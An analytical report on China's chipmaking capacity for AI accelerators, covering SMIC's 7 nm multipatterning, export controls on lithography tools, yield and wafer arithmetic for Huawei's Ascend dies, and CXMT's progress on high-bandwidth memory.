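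The investment figures come from two company announcements. In 2021 SMIC announced plans to spend $8.87 billion on a fab in Shanghai for 100,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and above. In 2020 TSMC announced a $12 billion fab in Arizona for 20,000 wafers a month at 5 nm. Building in the United States costs more than in China, so the difference is only partly due to the node. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated the wafer prices for TSMC in 2020, and both prices have probably changed since.

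Actual revenue per wafer in China is closer to the mature column. SMIC earned about $1,008 per 200 mm equivalent in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2,270 for the area of a 300 mm wafer. Hua Hong's wafer revenue for the last quarter of 2025 works out to about $990 for the same area, less than half of SMIC's figure.

China's share of world capacity is large for mature nodes and small for advanced ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's lobby group, and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2024 that China had 33% of the world's capacity for logic at 28 nm and above in 2022, 6% at 10 to 22 nm, and practically none below 10 nm. They expected these shares to reach 37%, 19% and 2% by 2032. The starting figures are now four years old, and China's share below 10 nm has probably grown faster than they forecast. Within China, OECD data on fabs show about eleven times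 as much capacity for mature logic as for logic below 20 nm.

### Why a 28 nm line can't simply switch to 7 nm

Wafer size alone prevents China from converting many of its mature lines to advanced production. The tools for 7 nm production are built for 300 mm wafers, while much of the older industry uses 200 mm wafers. The smaller wafers accounted for 21% of SMIC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and 38% of Hua Hong's revenue in the last quarter of 2025.

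A 28 nm line does use 300 mm wafers, and much of it could be reused for a 7 nm process. This includes the building, the power and pure-water systems, the robots that carry the wafers, and many of the machines that clean, polish and heat wafers or implant atoms in the silicon. The line would also have immersion scanners, lithography machines that project ultraviolet light through a film of water to print finer patterns. Foundries without extreme ultraviolet lithography use these scanners for 7 nm, although older models may not align successive patterns accurately enough.

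Chips are harder to print at 7 nm than at 28 nm because their lines are closer together. An immersion scanner can print lines as close as about 80 nm apart, centre to centre, in one exposure. The tightest wiring in a typical 28 nm process is spaced about 90 nm apart, so one exposure is enough. At 7 nm the spacing is about 40 nm, so the foundry has to build up the pattern in several rounds. It can print every second line, etch them and then print the lines between. Or it can coat the sides of temporary lines with a thin film and remove the lines, which leaves two narrow walls in place of each line. Each round needs more deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement.

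The converted line would therefore need many more etching and deposition machines, some of a different kind. Carving tall, thin fins of equal shape across a whole wafer takes very precise etching, and coating them evenly requires machines that lay down a film one layer of atoms at a time. The foundry would also need better instruments for finding misaligned patterns. Since October 2022, American export controls have restricted the sale of equipment to Chinese fabs that make logic chips with fins, so the missing machines are often the hardest to buy.

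Even with all the machines in place, the line would process fewer wafers. If the immersion scanners are the slowest part, then

wafers per month = exposures the scanners can make per month ÷ exposures per wafer

Suppose a line's immersion scanners can make one million exposures a month. The line can finish 100,000 wafers a month if its 28 nm process needs 10 exposures per wafer, but fewer than 29,000 if it switches to a 7 nm process that needs 35. These numbers are invented, but they show why a line's wafer capacity changes when a foundry converts it to another node. The foundry would also lose months of production while engineers installed machines and tuned the new process, and yields would be low at first.

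The lost output would be expensive at the moment because the mature lines are nearly full. SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 95.8% a year earlier, according to *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026). Its capacity had reached 1.12 million wafers a month in 200 mm equivalents. Hua Hong had 636,000 and ran at 102.9%, which is possible because it measures output against estimated capacity. Its chairman, Peng Bai, said that supply of some products was getting tight even as the company expanded, and he expected volumes and prices to keep rising for some time, according to *半导体巨头华虹宏力三季报大爆发！并入华力微后净利大增136%，Q4指引再向好* (黄, 2026). Such a foundry has good commercial reasons to leave its mature lines alone and build any advanced capacity separately.

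If a foundry did convert a line, official output would probably fall. Ignoring defects, a line that processes 10,000 wafers a month of 2 mm² chips makes about 350 million circuits a month, or 0.7% of China's average monthly output in 2026. Conversion would remove those circuits from the count. With the invented exposure figures, the line could then process about 2,900 wafers a month at 7 nm. At 30 accelerators per wafer, this would yield enough logic dies for roughly a million accelerators a year, two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

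## Advanced logic: from lithography tools to working dies

Most makers of advanced chips print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it makes the logic dies for Huawei's accelerators with immersion scanners, the deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines that 28 nm lines also use. This requires many more steps, which take time and ruin some of the dies. To estimate how much accelerator logic China can make, we therefore need the number of working dies per wafer as well as the number of wafers.

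### Printing fine lines with coarse light

The closest line spacing that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

spacing = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ NA

NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion scanner has a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, so its theoretical limit is about 71 nm, and foundries reach about 80 nm in practice. An EUV scanner has an NA of only 0.33, but its wavelength is 13.5 nm, so its theoretical limit is about 20 nm, and foundries reach roughly 30 nm in practice.

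Huawei's Ascend 950 needs lines much closer together than 80 nm. SMIC makes its logic dies on the N+3 process, which also produces the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut up a Kirin 9030 for the research firm SemiAnalysis and measured its layers under an electron microscope. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* reports that the transistor fins were about 32 nm apart.

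Judging from the pattern of the fins, SMIC probably makes them by self-aligned quadruple patterning, which turns each line the scanner prints into four. The scanner first prints temporary lines 128 nm apart, a spacing it can easily achieve. SMIC coats the sides of these lines with a film and then removes the lines, which leaves two thin walls for each one and halves the spacing to 64 nm. Repeating the procedure with the walls as the temporary lines halves the spacing again, to 32 nm. Stopping after the first round is called double patterning.

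| Layer of the Kirin 9030 | Spacing | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| First wiring layer | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Second and third wiring layers | 38 and 40 nm | Double patterning |
| Fifth to seventh wiring layers | 80 to 82 nm | Single exposure |

The first wiring layer is finer than the 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop processors, which are made with a far more advanced process. Ahmad and Wagner warn against reading much into this, because that layer connects transistors only within a small block of the circuit.

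Quadruple patterning produces a regular grid of parallel lines, but a circuit needs some of those lines to stop partway. SMIC has to cut them with further exposures, each of which must line up with the pattern already on the wafer. If lines and gaps are equally wide, a cut can miss by 8 nm at 32 nm spacing before it touches the neighbouring line, compared with 22 nm at the 90 nm spacing of a typical 28 nm process. Small errors in the first round of patterning also carry over into later rounds. In the Kirin's first wiring layer, the wires alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm wide, which is consistent with quadruple patterning.

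### SMIC's 7 nm family

SMIC began shipping 7 nm class chips in about 2022 with its N+1 process. Its successor, N+2, appeared in Huawei's phones in late 2023, and N+3 followed with the Kirin 9030 in 2025. SMIC doesn't publish a roadmap for these processes, so most of what outsiders know comes from teardowns. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, N+3 is a scaled-down version of the earlier 7 nm processes and remains well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

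The table gives densities in millions of transistors per square millimetre. The N+2 figure is inferred from two dimensions of the basic circuit block, both of which shrank by about 9.5% between N+2 and N+3. N+4 and N+5 are Ahmad and Wagner's projections of the processes SMIC could develop next. The figure for N3P, which TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, comes from Epoch AI.

| Process | Density | Status |
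|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | about 93 | In production |
| TSMC N6 | 108 | In production, with EUV |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | In production |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | Projected |
| SMIC N+5 | 164 | Projected |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | In production, with EUV |

N+3 is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, even though N6 uses EUV. This is partly due to finer lines. SMIC also shrinks each block of the circuit by using just two fins per transistor and placing electrical contacts directly above the transistors instead of beside them.

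SMIC would probably need quadruple patterning for one or two more wiring layers to reach the density projected for N+4. Ahmad and Wagner expect the step from N+3 to N+4 to take longer, cost more and leave less room for error than the step from N+2 to N+3. N+5 would require SMIC to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay on N+3 for its 2027 accelerator, the Ascend 960, and thinks it will probably move to N+4 with the 970 in late 2028.

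### Tool controls and the machines already in China

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to a Chinese chip factory. The rules for immersion scanners are looser. The most accurate models have needed a Dutch export licence since 2023 and the older ones since 2024, but the government can still approve sales. The NXT:1980, an older model, is accurate enough for 7 nm class chips, and Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) found in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, another SemiAnalysis report, that ASML could still sell it to Chinese firms, including certain SMIC sites.

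American controls also cover machines for etching, deposition and measurement, but many of these controls depend on what the buyer's factory makes. A fab that officially produces 28 nm chips can import machines that an advanced fab cannot, though many of these machines would work in both. Patel and colleagues also point out that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt new American rules about six months later, or never, which gives Chinese firms time to order years' worth of equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers. Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* that ASML still expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026.

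A bill in the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would close much of this gap. It targets sales of all immersion scanners to China and support for those already there. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reports that allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before the United States imposed its own on their companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from early December 2026 that Congress was on track to pass the act within days as part of the annual defence bill.

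The Dutch government opposes the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). If it passes, the Netherlands will ask Washington not to enforce it.

The ban on servicing may matter more than the ban on sales, because China already has a large stock of machines. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years in lithography, puts the stock at about 350 immersion scanners worth more than $25 billion.

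A rough calculation suggests that this is far more than China's 7 nm lines need. An NXT:1980 is rated to expose about 275 wafers an hour, or nearly 200,000 a month. If maintenance and careful alignment cut this in half, and a 7 nm wafer needs 35 immersion exposures (the invented figure from the earlier example of a converted line), one scanner could handle about 2,800 wafers a month, and 21 scanners could handle 60,000. Even if the true number of scanners were three times as high, it would be less than a fifth of the stock. Memory and 28 nm factories need the other scanners, but a government that gave priority to accelerators could move some of them or take them apart for spares.

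Other machines may be harder to find. In early 2026 Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not yet have the machines that go with it, so some of the equipment might not form working production lines that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. He did not say which machines were missing or whether they were for advanced lines. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, that SMIC had earlier overcome an important obstacle to expanding 7 nm production by acquiring American deposition and other tools, according to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

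Chinese companies are also developing their own machines. Huawei created the toolmaker SiCarrier, which had raised $2.8 billion by September 2025. Lithography is the most difficult part, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese versions of the advanced machines will be ready before 2030. @lithos_graphein is even more sceptical. Japan's Nikon already builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's but cannot get them into advanced fabs, so a working machine alone would not get a Chinese newcomer into those fabs either.

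@lithos_graphein nevertheless opposes the MATCH Act, arguing that if ASML had to abandon its machines in China, local engineers would be free to service them, take them apart and collect the data they generate, which ASML uses to improve its designs. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, whose company would lose sales if the act passed, also argues that it would speed up Chinese development. Both arguments assume that Chinese engineers could keep the machines running without ASML, which they have not yet had to do on this scale. If they couldn't, the act would reduce output at existing lines and slow new ones.

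The controls also cover design software. Huawei has no access to the leading American programs and has relied on Chinese tools for several generations of phone chips, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

### How many advanced wafers China can process

Estimates of advanced capacity differ by a factor of more than two. The figures below are in 300 mm wafers a month. Patel and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative. The other two estimates come from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and the bank UBS, and Tom's Hardware reported both in early 2026.

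| Estimate | What it covers | 2025 or early 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025 | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei | China, 7 nm and 5 nm class | Below 20,000 | Target of 100,000 within one to two years |
| UBS | China, about 28 nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000 | Target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027 |

The UBS figures include older processes, so they can't confirm either of the others. UBS also expected 50,000 to 60,000 wafers or more for 2026, but it calls this "capacity expansion", which could mean capacity added each year rather than the total. The difference between Nikkei and SemiAnalysis is harder to explain. Nikkei's sources may have described actual output, while Patel and colleagues estimate what the installed machines could produce, or one of the two figures may be wrong.

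SMIC's overall plans leave room for the higher estimate. Zhao expected the company to add capacity for about 40,000 wafers a month of all kinds in 2026. SemiAnalysis's forecast increase from 45,000 to 60,000 advanced wafers a month would account for a little over a third of that. At 60,000, advanced wafers would make up about 12% of SMIC's total capacity.

SMIC may not remain the only producer. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong's group because the government told it to. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month at Hua Hong by the end of 2026.

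Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. They also cite reports that the fabs they believe Huawei owns and runs could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. More recent accounts are more modest. Tom's Hardware describes pilot lines at two Huawei-linked companies, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, which are working on processes beyond 10 nm. Its *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated factories, which could exceed the output of SMIC's comparable lines once fully operational. None of these accounts includes a figure for accelerator dies from a Huawei fab, so estimates for 2026 depend mainly on SMIC.

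### From wafers to working dies

A common approximation for the number of complete dies on a round wafer is

dies per wafer = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and A the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by that of a die, and the second subtracts the losses at the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a 400 mm² die, the size Huawei uses in the Ascend 950, the result is 177 − 33, or about 143 after rounding. The earlier estimate of 30 accelerators per wafer left out the edge, so it was somewhat too high.

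The yield formula from earlier gives the share of these dies that work:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Any value of D, the density of defects, is an assumption. The example from Epoch AI of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield implies

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm² = 0.26 defects per cm²

The next table applies this value to the 400 mm² die and to the 665 mm² die of the older Ascend 910C.

| | Ascend 950 die | Ascend 910C die |
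|---|---|---|
| Area | 400 mm² | 665 mm² |
| Complete dies per wafer | 143 | 80 |
| Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | 35% | 18% |
| Working dies per wafer | 51 | 14 |
| Two-die accelerators per wafer | 25 | 7 |

A wafer provides more than three and a half times as many working dies at 400 mm² as at 665 mm². Each smaller die has 40% less area and holds fewer circuits, so the total area of working dies is a fairer comparison. That total is about 20,300 mm² per wafer for the smaller die and about 9,500 mm² for the larger, so Huawei gets roughly twice as much usable silicon from each wafer with the smaller die.

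Huawei plans to make about 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which would require 1.5 million working dies. At 51 working dies per wafer, that is about 29,000 wafers a year, or only 2,500 a month, before packaging losses. The same number of accelerators made with the 910C's larger dies would take about 8,800 wafers a month.

These results depend heavily on the density of defects:

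| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 137 mm² phone chip | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Wafers a month for 750,000 accelerators with 400 mm² dies | The same with 665 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 87% | 67% | 1,300 | 3,000 |
| 0.26 | 70% | 35% | 2,500 | 8,800 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 14% | 6,400 | 43,000 |
| 1.00 | 25% | 2% | 48,000 | 1.2 million |

At 0.50 defects per cm², SMIC could still make phone chips, since half of them would work. Accelerators with the old, large dies would need nearly all the capacity that Patel and colleagues attribute to SMIC at the end of 2025. The smaller dies would need 6,400 wafers a month, which is high but feasible, so they also protect Huawei against a year of poor yields at SMIC.

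Multipatterning lowers yield because it adds steps, and each step adds defects. Suppose that the 0.26 defects per cm² are spread evenly over all the steps, and that another foundry could make the same die with a quarter fewer steps by using EUV. Its defect density would fall to 0.195 per cm², and the yield of a 400 mm² die would rise from 35% to 46%. The foundry would get about 30% more accelerators from the same number of wafers.

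The formula assumes that defects fall at random. Real defects tend to cluster, so more of them land on dies that are already bad, and large dies do somewhat better than the formula predicts. Designers can also build in spare computing cores and switch off the faulty ones. But some dies without defects run too slowly or use too much power, and the formula counts those as good.

### Reported yields and production time

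Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's yield on AI chips to reach 30% by the end of 2025, with about 7,000 wafers a month going mainly to Ascend dies. These figures come from part of a report that someone shared on social media, as described in Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, Huawei's biggest Chinese rival, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

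If both figures refer to dies of about 665 mm², the yield formula gives 0.18 defects per cm² for the first and 0.24 for the second. The assumed 0.26 is therefore reasonable, and perhaps slightly pessimistic. But neither report gives the die area, and Cambricon's dies are made on N+2. N+3 is newer and uses more quadruple patterning, so its yield could well be lower.

Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months from the start of a wafer to a finished Ascend accelerator. According to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, six of those months are for the wafer and two are for packaging and assembly, while TSMC's figure of about three months covers only the wafer. Six months against three is therefore a fairer comparison than the eight against three that Tom's Hardware gives.

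A long production time delays any increase in a fab's output, though it doesn't reduce output once the line is full. An accelerator that Huawei finishes in December 2026 started as a wafer in April or earlier. Output for 2026 therefore depends on SMIC's capacity between about May 2025 and April 2026, so the SemiAnalysis figure of 45,000 wafers is more relevant than the 60,000 for 2026. Yields also improve more slowly, because engineers who change an early step may wait months to test the finished dies. And if a machine drifts out of adjustment, more wafers pass through it before anyone finds out.

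### The dies from TSMC

Huawei's chip output in 2024 and 2025 is a poor guide to how much SMIC can produce, because many of the dies came from Taiwan. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million and says Sophgo bought them for Huawei.

The figures of $500 million and 2.9 million dies are fairly consistent. At the estimated 2020 price of $9,300 for a 7 nm wafer, $500 million would buy about 54,000 wafers. To get 2.9 million dies from them, TSMC would need about 54 working dies out of 80 on each wafer. That is a yield of 67%, which is plausible for a process it had run for years.

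At 14 dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed far more wafers to make the same dies, about 203,000. That is four and a half months of production using all the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis estimated for the end of 2025.

The stock was large enough to cover everything Huawei shipped in those two years. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 accelerators in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. Together these contain about 2 million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million. SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then, so not all of them came from the stock. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to last until about mid-2026.

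CSIS gives a lower figure. Its industry sources believed Huawei had enough dies for about a million 910Cs, of which roughly 750,000 would be usable, according to Zafar. Even the lower figure would cover most of Huawei's 2025 output.

TSMC may also have helped indirectly. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make its server processors and network switches, which would leave more of SMIC's wafers for accelerators.

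### Does logic still limit output?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that by the end of that year SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production, because high-bandwidth memory had become the scarcer part. They also cited trade talks in which Beijing had asked Washington to relax the controls on this memory, but not those on lithography tools or access to TSMC.

Logic had been scarce before that. In November 2024, SMIC was unable to meet demand for its 7 nm wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions freeze Huawei's Ascend AI chips on older 7nm process node*. Some observers think logic is still scarce. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called the shortage of these wafers a more immediate problem for China than chip design.

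The yield arithmetic helps explain how they can disagree. The table estimates how many wafers a month the main customers would need for the chips they want in 2026, again at 0.26 defects per cm² and before packaging losses. The Ascend numbers are Epoch AI's median estimates. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and the figure of 30 million phone processors is an assumption. The Cambricon estimate is based on the 300,000 large processors in the company's 2026 plan, assuming two 665 mm² dies per processor and a 20% die yield.

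| Customer and product | Units | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 950 | 1.07 million | 3,500 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910C, with all dies from SMIC | 430,000 | 5,000 |
| Huawei, phone processors | 30 million | 7,800 |
| Cambricon, large processors | 300,000 | 3,100 |
| Total | | 19,400 |

If China can process 45,000 advanced wafers a month, these customers would use less than half. If Nikkei's figure of below 20,000 is right, they would use all of them, leaving none for the other chipmakers waiting for capacity. The disagreement about logic is therefore largely about SMIC's capacity, which nobody outside the company can settle. Yield matters just as much, because at 0.50 defects per cm², making the chips in Huawei's three rows alone would take about 45,000 wafers a month.

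Phones take up the largest share in this estimate. Ten million phone processors need about 2,600 wafers a month, slightly more than 750,000 Ascend 950PRs need. Huawei could double its output of that accelerator if it gave up ten million phone chips and the memory and packaging were available. Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for Huawei to make so many phone chips, because other Chinese phone brands can still order theirs from TSMC. Phone chips are good business, though, and their smaller dies are better suited to a process with many defects.

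Huawei's product plans suggest that memory was scarcer than logic when it designed the 950 series. If logic dies had been the scarcest part, Huawei would have had good reason to save them for the 950DT instead of also putting them in the 950PR, which has slower memory.

The 950PR does not depend on high-bandwidth memory, yet Tom's Hardware reports that 750,000 units will fall short of demand and that the price has risen by about 20%. Something else must be limiting its production. SMIC's wafer supply is an obvious candidate, but the cause could also be packaging, a shortage of ordinary memory or the eight months between a new order and the finished product.

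Logic could become a tighter limit later in the decade. Epoch AI expects most of the performance gains planned up to the Ascend 970 to come from larger dies or more dies per package. If each accelerator used four 400 mm² dies instead of two, 750,000 accelerators would need about 4,900 wafers a month at the same yield. Huawei could also respond to scarce memory by pairing more logic with each gigabyte, but Epoch AI warns that SMIC's wafer output could then become the limit.

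## High-bandwidth memory: the scarcest input

At an assumed 0.26 defects per cm², one SMIC wafer provides logic dies for about 25 Ascend 950 accelerators. One CXMT wafer made into HBM provides enough memory for only about four 950DTs, so CXMT would have to process about six wafers for each one at SMIC. CXMT also started making HBM in volume only in late 2026, when Huawei's stock of foreign HBM was running out.

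### From DRAM wafer to memory stack

An HBM stack begins as a wafer of DRAM dies. Each bit is stored as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, which a transistor connects to the rest of the circuit. In ordinary DRAM, signals leave through contacts on one face of the die, but in a stack they have to pass through the silicon to reach the dies above and below. The manufacturer therefore etches deep, narrow holes into the wafer and fills them with copper to make through-silicon vias (TSVs). CXMT's newest stack has about 3,000 TSVs in each layer, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026).

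At first the vias end partway through the wafer. The manufacturer glues the wafer to a rigid carrier and grinds down its back until about 50 micrometres remain, less than the thickness of a sheet of paper, which exposes the copper in the vias. After sawing the wafer into dies, the manufacturer stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die and joins them with tiny solder bumps. The base die handles the traffic between the stack and the accelerator's logic die. The manufacturer then tests the finished stack at full speed, since a single slow layer can make it unusable.

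HBM has gone through several generations, in the order HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives the industry standard for HBM3E as 1,024 data lines that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits per second. With eight bits to a byte, that makes

1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 = 1,229 gigabytes per second

for one stack. An ordinary PC memory module has 64 data lines and delivers around 50 gigabytes per second. Eight dies of 24 gigabits each give a stack of 24 gigabytes, and twelve give 36.

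### How losses multiply in a stack

A stack of untested dies would work only if every die did. At the 70% yield Epoch AI assumes for a small chip, about half of two-die stacks would work (0.7²), but only 6% of eight-die stacks (0.7⁸). Manufacturers therefore test the dies first and stack only the good ones, so they lose one die to a defect instead of a whole stack.

Tests before stacking can't catch the damage that happens during stacking. A thin die may crack, or a bump may fail to connect. If each layer goes on successfully with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ:

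| Success rate per layer | Eight layers | Twelve layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% |
| 95.6% | 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

Each failure also wastes the good dies in the stack. The share of all DRAM dies that end up in working stacks is

overall yield = yield of the dies × yield of the stacking

The only published breakdown of CXMT's HBM yield comes from HardverFokusz.hu, a small Hungarian site, which gives 30% for the wafer stage and 70% for stacking. The article's wording is muddled, but multiplying the two gives 21%, close to the overall yield of about 20% that it reports.

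If the split is right, CXMT loses far more at the wafer stage than in stacking. That would fit the view in Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* that assembling a stack is easier than making modern DRAM dies. But CXMT is good at making DRAM dies. Its yield on DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, is reportedly above 90%, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #17 nm*.

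Larger dies explain only a little of the difference. CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 die measures about 67 mm², so a 90% yield implies 0.16 defects per cm². A plausible size for an HBM die is 120 mm², and at that defect density 83% of dies that size would work. Most of the remaining losses would have to come from the vias and the thinning, or from dies that store data correctly but run too slowly.

HBM also uses more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM. The vias and the wide interface take up silicon that could otherwise hold memory cells, and a low yield raises the area behind each usable bit further:

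relative wafer area per bit = relative die area per bit × yield of ordinary DRAM ÷ yield of HBM

If an HBM die needs twice as much area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and ordinary DRAM yields 90%, then at a 70% HBM yield a gigabyte of HBM takes 2.6 times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. At a 25% yield, it takes 7.2 times as much. The doubled area is an assumption, but the first result is close to the ratio of about three that Micron, the American memory maker, gave for its HBM3E in 2024.

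### The 2024 controls and the rush to buy

Until the end of 2024, Chinese accelerator makers could buy their HBM abroad. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made it then, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026). On 2 December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced restrictions on HBM sales to China and required full compliance by 31 December. The restrictions also apply to SK Hynix and Samsung, which are South Korean, because their production relies on American technology.

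The controls apply above a threshold of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of stack area. An HBM2E stack delivers about 460 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 mm², which is about twice the limit. The controls therefore cover HBM2E too, although Patel and colleagues describe them as covering only more advanced memory.

Chinese buyers had expected the rule for months. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks that these buyers obtained in total, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Seven million of those arrived in the few weeks between the announcement and the deadline. Samsung had a reason to sell because it had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western accelerators.

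Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks, of 16 gigabytes each, to estimate how many Huawei had left at the beginning of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of them. It also assumes that 80% of packages work, so Huawei uses more stacks than its finished accelerators contain.

| Huawei's stock of foreign HBM | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| Huawei's 80% of 13 million | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, four stacks each | −1.5 |
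| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, eight stacks each | −6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses. At the 2025 rate of 610,000 a year, Huawei would use them up in less than six months, so Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. The size of the remainder depends heavily on the share of stacks Huawei is assumed to have received. A 70% share would leave enough for only 150,000 accelerators, and a 90% share would leave enough for 410,000. Even with a 90% share, the stock would run out within about eight months at the 2025 rate.

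Huawei puts these stacks into more 910Cs because it can't use them in its newer 950DT. They are mostly 16-gigabyte HBM2E, too small even for the 96-gigabyte version of that chip. Four HBM2E stacks would also provide less than half of the 4 terabytes per second that Huawei lists for it.

Some foreign HBM has reached China since the export controls, but nobody outside the trade knows how much. Epoch AI estimates the amount from the published revenue of two distributors of Samsung chips. It counts all revenue above their usual level as restricted sales to China and converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte. It estimates that imports in 2025 left enough HBM in stock for another 150,000 910Cs, bringing the 2026 total to 430,000, and that imports in 2026 could supply 80,000 950DTs. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and treats it as a scenario.

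The price of HBM alone could change the estimate several-fold. If 80% of packages work and 80% of the memory goes to Huawei, 80,000 accelerators with 96 gigabytes each correspond to 12 million gigabytes, or $180 million of unusual revenue at $15 per gigabyte. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would correspond to only about 27,000 accelerators. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that the flow through these two distributors had stopped, although there could be others.

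### Where CXMT stands

CXMT has moved quickly, but its best product in late 2025 was HBM2, and ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* put the company more than two generations behind the three leaders. The article added that HBM3E would be a tremendous achievement for China. CXMT was supposed to follow with HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but it had placed no orders for mass production when Wccftech published *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* after that year's Semicon China trade fair.

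By the end of summer CXMT was making trial batches of HBM3E instead. In October, according to Popa, Reuters reported that several Chinese chip designers had received samples and that limited production would begin within two months. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, were among those testing the samples. CXMT sent out two versions, a standard design and an update meant to improve yields.

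Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable at that point, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. The 950DT needs 1 terabyte per second from each of its four stacks to reach its listed speed. Stacks running at the HBM3 standard's limit of about 0.82 terabytes per second would leave it 18% short.

Accounts from late November and December disagree about how far CXMT has come since. Morgan Stanley wrote on 5 December that the company had entered volume production in November with a yield of about 40% (林, 2026, *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*). On 3 December, Nomura had put the yield at only about 25%.

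| Source | CXMT's HBM3E yield | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters' sources, October | 20–30% | Before limited production |
| HardverFokusz.hu, October | about 20% | 30% for wafers, 70% for stacking |
| Nomura, 3 December | about 25% | After final testing |
| Morgan Stanley, 5 December | about 40% | Volume production |

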